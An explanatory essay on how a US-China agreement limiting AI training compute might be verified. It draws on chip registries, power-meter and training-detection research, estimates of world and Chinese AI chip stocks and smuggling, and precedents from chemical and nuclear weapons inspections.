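The US and Chinese governments agreed to keep talking about AI when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House as saying that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The American account adds a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account covers exchanging views, jointly preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

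None of these measures came with verification or enforcement, and the War on the Rocks article says that they aren't arms control. It compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline can stop a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi's broader remark that the two countries should "ensure that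 AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting chips would not show compliance, because the understanding is about who makes decisions in a command post.

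The United States and China are still competing over the chips themselves. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The day before, the State Department had released a declaration by partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group of 26 signatories that aims to secure AI supply chains. The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes the group as a non-binding political declaration. These measures restrict who gets chips, but an agreement on training compute would also have to restrict what chip owners, including those in the United States, do with them.

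### What states would have to declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agreement might work and includes a full draft text. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a set amount of computation and approves and monitors runs in a band below it.

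The coalition would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones as factories make them, and gather them in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside those facilities, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university could keep two servers with eight H100s each in its basement, but not three. A baseline declaration would therefore have to list a great many small collections of chips as well as the giant data centres.

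A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China would also do their own, because neither would trust the other or an international agency to do it alone. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence, power consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places nobody declared. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later allow fewer visits, but the coalition would still have to develop them. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign such an agreement, and that verification could leak sensitive information.

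Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, don't argue for a particular limit. They consider how states could check many possible rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A party would declare its models, data and code as well as its computing. Inspectors would then have four tasks:

| Task | Example of a violation |
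|---|---|
| Check that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed | A developer understates how much computation it used to train a model |
| Check that declared models, data and code have the required properties | A model fails a safety test that its developer says it passed |
| Check that known data centres did no undeclared work | A declared data centre secretly trains a second model |
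| Check that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | A government runs a data centre that it left off the list |

The first two tasks concern whether the declaration is correct, and the last two whether it is complete. The third task has no equivalent in the example of the army with the barn, because a shell that inspectors have counted and locked in a depot can't be fired while it stays there, but someone can use a chip to break the rules without removing it from its rack.

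Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of verification for these tasks, so that one could still work if another failed.

| Layer | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they compute | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Inspectors need suitable devices and a way to analyse the data |
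| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computation and re-run parts of the declared work | Inspectors need tested sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations on their own | Other countries can't easily check what they find |

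They think any one of the layers, if complete, could verify compliance by itself. But none is complete, and they expect the first three to remain open to evasion until engineers solve a long list of problems. States could set up the other three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well those layers would work. El Salvador's arms caches show that a secret can last even when many people must know part of it.

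Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refused to cooperate, the others could either presume that it had violated the agreement or treat the refusal itself as a violation. The second option seems better after what happened in Iraq, because it doesn't treat obstruction as proof of a hidden stock.

### One server, from delivery to scrap

Suppose a data centre in a participating country buys a server with eight AI chips, each counted as one H100-equivalent. The steps below illustrate what a declaration would involve day to day. No agreement sets them out; they combine the two proposals with what inspectors have done for missiles and uranium.

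The owner first declares the server, giving the type and number of chips, the building and rack that hold them, and the company that owns them. The declaration should also name any customers who rent the chips from abroad. The American restrictions of 16 November were partly meant to address such rentals.

Inspectors then visit the site. If it holds 1,250 such servers, or 10,000 chips, they can count the servers in a day or two and open a random sample, as they would with crates of shells, to check that each contains eight chips of the declared type. They might also time a standard calculation on each sampled server, since a weaker chip with a false label would take longer.

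Next, each chip needs an identifier. Inspectors would want one that is harder to copy than the manufacturer's serial number, because serial numbers alone have reportedly failed in export checks on AI chips. The IAEA, for example, identifies its metal seals by recording random scratches inside them. A secret key built into each chip could identify it electronically, but inspectors would then depend on the company that made the chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with on-chip methods.

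A seal or camera can show that nobody has removed the chips since the last visit. Servers are harder to monitor this way than a cylinder of uranium, which can sit untouched for years. A running server needs power, cooling and network cables, and technicians have to open it when a part fails. Each time they do, the inspectors lose continuity of knowledge unless somebody watches the repair. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still need to be designed.

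All this goes into a registry, which records every server's identifier, location, owner and condition. The registry should start with the factory's records, so that a chip appears in it before its first owner can leave it out. Scher and colleagues can propose this because few companies make advanced chips. But Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to build up its own chip industry. If China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will cover less of its stock, and a registry would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

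Three years later the owner sells the server. Both buyer and seller notify the registry, and inspectors check the identifiers when the server arrives. By then, it may have gone unseen for weeks. Iraqi missile parts and Syrian gas cylinders disappeared during intervals like this.

When the server is worn out, an inspector records the identifiers of all eight chips, watches a machine shred the chips, and closes the entry. The inspector must record the identifiers before the shredding because the scraps of six chips look much like the scraps of eight. The order mattered for the same reason with Iraq's melted rockets.

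The registry makes it possible to draw up a material balance. Suppose the site starts the year with 1,250 servers, receives 100, sells 40 and scraps 10. It should have 1,300. If inspectors find 1,297, three servers are unaccounted for, with 24 chips in total. That is more than Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. The site may have hidden the servers, or a technician may have thrown them out after they failed without recording it.

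### Counted chips can do undeclared work

Even if all 1,300 servers are in their racks with every seal intact, the owner could use them to train a model that the agreement forbids. Inspectors therefore need a second balance, for computation. They take the work the chips could have done in a month and subtract the work the owner declared and the capacity that sat idle. Any remainder may be undeclared work. Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting.

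Part of verifying a declaration is checking that the declared work took place. Inspectors could choose a few steps of a training run at random, repeat them on their own chips from the same starting point, and see whether the results match. They would need the developer's code, data and partly trained model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides guard, so that neither can copy what goes in, but no such clusters exist yet.

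But a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work was real. To find out whether the chips did anything else, inspectors need to measure their total work in a way the owner can't falsify. Electricity use is a natural candidate, because every operation uses some energy and an inspector can meter the power cable without trusting anything inside the building.

### How much work can a power meter exclude?

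Estimating computation from electricity use is like estimating a delivery van's mileage from its fuel bills. Suppose a van burns between 5 and 10 litres per 100 km, depending on its load. If it has used 40 litres, it could have driven 400 km with heavy loads or 800 km with light ones. A driver who declares 400 km could therefore have driven another 400 km on the same fuel.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the same uncertainty for an AI chip. Their measure, β, is the most hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, divided by the most computation the machine could have done over the same period in the declared number format. Chips can store numbers in longer or shorter formats, and they work faster with shorter ones. If β were 0.1, hidden work equal to a tenth of that maximum could go undetected.

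Two limits determine β, and the tighter one applies:

β = the smaller of [h × (r₂ − r₁) + m] / c and (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up. A declared operation uses between r₁ and r₂ of energy, and m is the uncertainty about the power the chip draws when it isn't calculating. The first limit on hidden work is the unexplained energy divided by c, the least energy a hidden operation could need. The second limit is time, because hidden work must fit into the part of the period that the declared work leaves free. The factor g allows for the higher speed of a shorter number format.

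Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. A declared operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one could cost as little as 0.51. Their figures put m at about 0.132 picojoules per operation of capacity, and g is 2. The worst case comes when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The energy limit is then

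(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, which is also 1.16. The meter could therefore fail to exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use the faster format.

This is an upper limit, and it may be pessimistic, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value worst for the inspector at the same time. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested it in practice, comparing honest runs with runs that used the same energy but included hidden work. Hidden work of up to 0.41 of capacity passed the test. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even at the lower figure, the power total alone is a weak check.

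Inspectors who know more can exclude more. Each row in this table adds to the ones above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and that the declared work used the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work really needed, from re-running it under the same operating conditions | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two tests with part of a real language model | 0.071 |
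| That the chip was active the whole time | 0.059 |

The last figure, 0.059, describes a favourable scenario, and no inspection system could achieve it today. The second row requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy each operation needs, and there is not yet a usable method for showing an outsider that speed. If the inspector doesn't know it, re-running the declared work leaves β at about 1. The last two rows are assumptions about what a cheat would be doing, and an inspector can't check them with the meter. They may be reasonable, since someone who wants to train a model has to do the calculations that training requires.

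Kimpson and colleagues suggest another plausible assumption, that developers would very probably train a frontier model in a longer number format because the short one isn't practical for this. If the hidden work has to use the same format as the declared work, the first row's figure falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

All these figures come from single A100s. The researchers took their energy readings from the chip's own sensor, which an inspector could not trust. An outside meter would also count the power used by cooling and voltage conversion, which is uncertain. The researchers offer no version of the calculation for a whole data centre. If the same fractions held at a site with 10,000 chips, 0.41 would equal the output of 4,100 chips and 0.059 the output of 590. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which the meter can't confirm.

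A chip registry can therefore balance exactly, like an inventory of finished fuel rods. But an account of what the chips did will have an unexplained remainder, as a plutonium plant's books do, and that remainder may be error or cheating. It is much larger than at a plutonium plant, at least with power meters alone.

### Can a meter recognise training?

Under some agreements, inspectors might need to recognise the type of computation a site does but not measure how much. For example, a site could promise to do only inference, which means running existing models. Scher and colleagues would begin their monitoring by distinguishing inference from training.

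In a large training run, thousands of chips usually calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power use during inference depends on the requests of many users and has no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method designed to find the training cycle in readings from a meter at the edge of the site.

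The rhythm drifts because one slow chip can delay all the others. The method therefore cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Training produces this pattern, while inference produces scattered peaks that don't join up. The researchers set the alarm to go off for only 1% of simulated five-minute recordings from a site that did inference in place of the main training run.

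In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter can be ordinary, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

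A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would produce about three alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by adding up the evidence over time. They aim for a 0.1% chance of ever accusing an honest site, and they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days.

They also simulated operators who knew the method and tried to defeat it. Most attempts achieved little. The best one hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the inspectors still caught 87% of such runs. In most of the 13% that escaped, longer observation wouldn't have helped. In tests with a very small language model, evasion forced the operator to use 93% more computation to reach the same result, as if it had lost nearly half its chips. Whether the increase would be as large for a developer of much larger models is unknown,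 and untested tactics may require less extra computation.

These results are more encouraging than those for total energy, but all the detection figures come from simulated power readings. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but had to build their own model of inference and haven't compared it with readings from a real site. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. A company that runs inference in large regular batches overnight could trigger a detection without breaking any rule, and inspectors would need another way to rule out training.

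Sensors closer to the chips can do better. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fast probe on a chip's power supply cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. But inspectors would have to fit such probes inside the servers, and could then learn much more about the owner's business.

A site allowed to train small models is harder to check, because the method would also detect its permitted runs. Inspectors would then have to work out the size of each run, again by measuring total energy, which rules out few possibilities. It should therefore be easier to verify that a site does no training than to verify that it stays below a limit. If an agreement permits some training, as Scher and colleagues' does, it would help to confine that training to a few separate sites and inspect those more closely.

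## How many AI chips could be missing from a first declaration?

Power meters only help at sites inspectors know about, so they can't show how many chips a first declaration leaves out. Public estimates put the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With those estimates alone, outsiders couldn't rule out that governments had together omitted a million or more. Factory records would remove much of this uncertainty, but smuggled chips would still be hard to count.

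### A handful of factories

A material balance for the world's chips would compare the number made with the number that owners have declared or scrapped. Exports move chips between countries, so they change the national balances but not the world total. Smuggling does the same, but without a record.

Production is unusually easy to estimate because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

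Inspectors could check these companies' records against one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TSMC used 100,000 packaging wafers, each with room for 30 chips. It could have packaged at most 3 million chips. If the chip designers reported selling 2.4 million, inspectors would ask whether the other 600,000 had failed their tests, were still in a warehouse or had gone to an unrecorded buyer. Memory deliveries would help them decide, because each type of chip needs a known amount of memory.

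The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes a detailed tally of AI chips, does a rougher version of this check. It compares the parts implied by its sales estimates with analysts' estimates of what the factories supplied, according to its *AI chip components documentation*.

The sales estimates come largely from company accounts. For example, Epoch AI starts from the $102.3 billion that Nvidia reported in computing revenue for the year to January 2025. If all of it had come from chips at an average of $25,000 each (an invented price), Nvidia would have sold 4.1 million, compared with 3.4 million at $30,000 each. Because the count depends on the assumed price, most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two.

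The tally covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller makers and unsold inventory, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

### Twenty million of what?

Koopmanschap and Barten used this tally in July 2026:

| Who owns the chips | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI names, mostly large American cloud providers | 15.7 |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 |
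| Others, including smaller known companies and unknown buyers | 3.36 |
| **Total** | **20.2** |

Although the units are called "chips", Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips can be much lower or higher than the number of H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips that Google designs, which had the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s, a model that Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules, equal only about 224,000 H100s.

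The figures are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share then at just over 5%, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. This share excludes smuggled chips.

The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's chip page gives no newer world total, but it reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, so buyers acquired about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as high, they would add about 34 million and bring the stock to roughly 54 million. More than half the computing power in a declaration made in early 2027 would then come from chips less than a year old.

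### No known owner, or no known address

The 3.36 million in the "others" row is the remainder after Epoch AI subtracts its estimates for the big buyers. It includes chips owned by companies such as Tesla, which has no row of its own. The other owners aren't named in public data, but they might be in a supplier's sales ledger.

An inspector who took such a remainder for a hidden stock could end up searching for chips that do not exist, because a mistake in the tally can inflate it. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "others", which had inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents.

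Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the bound assumes that companies with known purchases declare everything they bought. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Google has, could hide 100,000 by leaving 2% of its chips out of its declaration.

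Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Public research has matched only about 15% of the world total, or 3 million H100-equivalents, to particular facilities. The owners presumably know where the rest are, but inspectors would still have to check.

Some chips aren't yet in a working data centre. Assuming installation takes about three months, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million could have been with server assemblers, in transit or in unfinished buildings. A declaration that listed only working data centres would leave out about a fifth of the stock, even if nobody had hidden any chips.

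Rented chips could also be miscounted. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. An agreement would have to say whether the owner, the user or the host country declares each chip. Otherwise some chips could be declared three times and others not at all.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But trade statistics can miss a lot. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) shows that American production and reported imports of chips of all kinds account for only half of US consumption. A likely reason is that many chips arrive inside servers, phones and other goods that customs officers record under different headings.

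### Labelled as tea

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One part of the estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing on the way to their declared destination. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia equipment to a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though it alleges that most of the servers went there. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company,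 had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for.

Epoch AI then lowers the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raises it for undetected smuggling. The detection rate has the largest effect. Suppose proven cases came to 150,000 H100-equivalents. The true total would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI chose a central value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

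The other part of the estimate starts with vendors inside China. The researchers assume that between 38 and 150 were active in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They then allow for smuggled chips that never pass through a broker. This gives a central estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases.

The two results are reasonably close, which is some reason for confidence. But they share a few cases, and averaging them narrowed the combined range. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

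Two other groups have made similar estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes sellers using foreign shell companies and labelling shipments as tea or toys. CNAS also found 132 listings on Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, extends the estimate to 2025.

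| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

These three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's resale model follows the one CNAS used. ChinaTalk also counted the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although about a third of them were probably the weaker A100. The estimates can also change quickly. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

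Smuggling can make two declarations wrong. A company in Malaysia might list servers that have left its building, while China leaves them out of its own declaration. Smuggling doesn't increase the world's stock, because the chips were already counted under another buyer.

In November 2026, Donald Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia's chips to China. Business Today reports that this was the third such action he had authorised that year, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly opposed it. The signatories of that month's Pax Silica declaration committed to stronger safeguards against illicit transfers of sensitive AI technology. These measures could slow future smuggling and reveal past shipments, but they won't bring back chips that are already in China.

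A crackdown could also discourage people from declaring smuggled chips, because a list of serial numbers would help prosecutors trace the supplier. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a set date, like the one El Salvador's guerrillas had for the weapons they disclosed.

### How much does China have?

ChinaTalk tried to add up all the computing power available to Chinese companies. It arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

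| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's 1.12 million and its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents also add up to about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia and Huawei from Epoch AI, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk also counts about 200,000 H100-equivalents from smaller Chinese makers that Epoch AI doesn't track, including Alibaba's and Baidu's chip businesses. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat published data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China's infrastructure is opaque.

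ChinaTalk compared its count with a separate estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI models would need, which also came to about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within a factor of ten. The rented chips are the least certain part, because none of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

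An official total would help only if its units were clear. A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, but the comment does not specify how many bits the numbers in those operations have. An H100 can do about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and about 1 petaflop with 16-bit numbers. The total could therefore mean 0.8 million H100-equivalents if it counts 8-bit operations, 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit operations, or about 24 million, more than the whole world had, if it counts operations on ordinary 32-bit numbers.

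The difference between the 8-bit and 16-bit readings is 800,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the central estimate for smuggling. If China's baseline declaration gave a total in H100-equivalents without specifying the format, its rivals might assume the wrong one and accuse it of hiding chips. A dishonest government could also later choose whichever reading suited it. Declarations should therefore list the number of chips of each model, so that anyone can do the conversion.

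### One percent

An error of 1% in the world tally for 2025 would be about 202,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for more than 12,000 groups of 16, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. The rough projection for the end of 2026 is 54 million, and 1% of that would be 540,000.

Public estimates are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns 3.1 to 4.5 million chips of its own design, and the width of that range alone is about 7% of the world total. But an agreement would not have to rely on public estimates. If Google and its suppliers opened their records to inspectors, the inspectors could replace that range with a count.

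Even with open ledgers, inspectors would need to know what happened to each chip after its sale. The records are likely to be worst for retired chips. If owners had thrown away 2% of the 2025 stock without noting the serial numbers, about 400,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the balance. Epoch AI thinks retirements have had little effect on the total so far because most of the stock is new. Retirements will matter more as the chips sold in 2024 and 2025 wear out, so owners who want inspectors to believe a future declaration should start recording what they scrap.

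### Buying before the deadline

Governments would probably see a limit on AI chips coming, because negotiations take time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that some might stockpile chips beforehand so that they still have unmonitored ones when restrictions begin. At the rough sales rate for 2026, buyers who hid 2% of a year's purchases would have about 680,000 hidden H100-equivalents, slightly more than smugglers are thought to have brought into China in two years.

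It is legal to buy chips before an agreement, so purchases normally leave invoices and delivery records. Inspectors could ask for records dating from well before the talks began and compare them with the declaration. This would be harder where a country makes its own chips, because the manufacturer may help conceal the stock. UN inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where they could account for imported missiles much better than for those Iraq made itself. Imported memory and factory equipment might still give outsiders a partial check on Chinese production.

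Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if all new chips went into monitored facilities, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only when the agreement began. Collecting records before governments agree on any limit would make sense. In 2025, CNAS suggested that the United States require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips. These reports would help enforce today's rules and could later help check a baseline declaration.

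Military sites would be more difficult. Barnett expects that governments may have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to include them. An agreement that exempted those sites would leave out chips that could train a banned model.

A rival could try to estimate the exempt stock by subtraction. Suppose it estimates that a country has acquired 10 million H100-equivalents, give or take 1%, and the country declares 9.7 million at civilian sites. The remainder would be between 200,000 and 400,000, and the rival couldn't tell how many of those were in military buildings and how many were in an undeclared civilian one.

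A better rule would make each government declare how many chips its armed forces hold, even if it kept the addresses secret in a sealed list. The agreement could set a maximum, and inspectors could count new chips at a handover point without entering the bases. But they would have no count of the chips that entered the bases before the agreement.

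## How do inspectors look for sites nobody declared?

A supplier's ledger may show that 50,000 chips went to a buyer who never declared them, but inspectors still have to find out where the chips are. Weapons inspectors have had the same problem for decades. They can follow a lead to a particular place, or pick places at random and search them thoroughly. Treaties have mostly relied on leads, so inspectors depend on whoever provides those leads.

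### Five days' warning

The OPCW had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by the end of August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026). Most began with sites that states had declared, and its checks on the chemical industry also begin with declared plants and activities. For other places, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides challenge inspections. Any of its member states (193 in December 2025, according to SIPRI) can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

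The accused government can still delay. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site within 12 hours of their arrival, but it can keep them outside for up to 108 hours. With the minimum notice, it could have five days before they enter, and it need not record traffic on the first day. Once they are inside, it can cover equipment, shut down computers and limit them to a random selection of rooms, provided it tries to answer their concerns in some other way.

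A lorry could easily remove 100 shells in that time. Chemical agents can leave traces in a concrete floor for years, so inspectors may still find evidence in an empty room, but chips leave no such residue. If a government stripped the servers out of an undeclared data centre, inspectors would find cables, cooling plant and a large power supply. They could estimate the building's capacity, but not how many chips had been there.

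By 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one after the Douma attack of April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes, and questions the choice of one target. An inspection might have shown whether the suspicion about that site was right, and would have preserved the evidence. Syria did have undeclared sites, as inspectors found in 2026, but a request in 2018 would have helped only if it had named the right ones.

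Governments seldom explain why they didn't request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A government that names a building may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will claim that they cleared it of wrongdoing, even if it used the five days to empty the building. The accused government may also request an inspection in return. Member states still want the option, and the OPCW recorded in July 2025 that they had asked its staff to be better prepared to carry one out.

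### Wiping the walls for uranium

To strengthen its checks on completeness, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a supplement that states can add to their inspection agreements. More than 140 states had one in force by 2025. A state with a protocol must declare its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any building on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection.

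Inspectors' rights elsewhere are narrower. The agency can name any location in the country and ask to take samples there, usually by wiping surfaces with cloth to pick up microscopic particles, but it normally has to let the government explain first. A government that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at nearby locations or by other means, so the two can disagree over whether it has done enough.

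In September 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. When IAEA inspectors took samples there the following February, somebody had already removed the containers, but the samples held particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two other sites for months. When the inspectors got in, they found uranium particles at both. In 2025 the agency concluded that those two sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ended in the early 2000s, and that the warehouse had held leftover nuclear material or contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018.

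The inspectors found evidence many years after the work had stopped, but only because someone had told them where to look. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

### Spies, defectors and an empty tunnel

Leads like these often come from national intelligence agencies. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days earlier.

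Syria disguised a reactor in its eastern desert differently. American officials said in 2008 that it had hidden the reactor's recognisable shape behind outer walls and a false roof, and piped cooling water underground from the Euphrates. Satellites could photograph the building, but photographs taken inside were much better evidence of what it was. Israel bombed the building in 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor.

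Intelligence can also point to the wrong place. In 1998 American analysts suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let in an American team in May 1999, and the team found a large set of empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. The visit settled the suspicion about that site but could not show whether North Korea had secret sites elsewhere.

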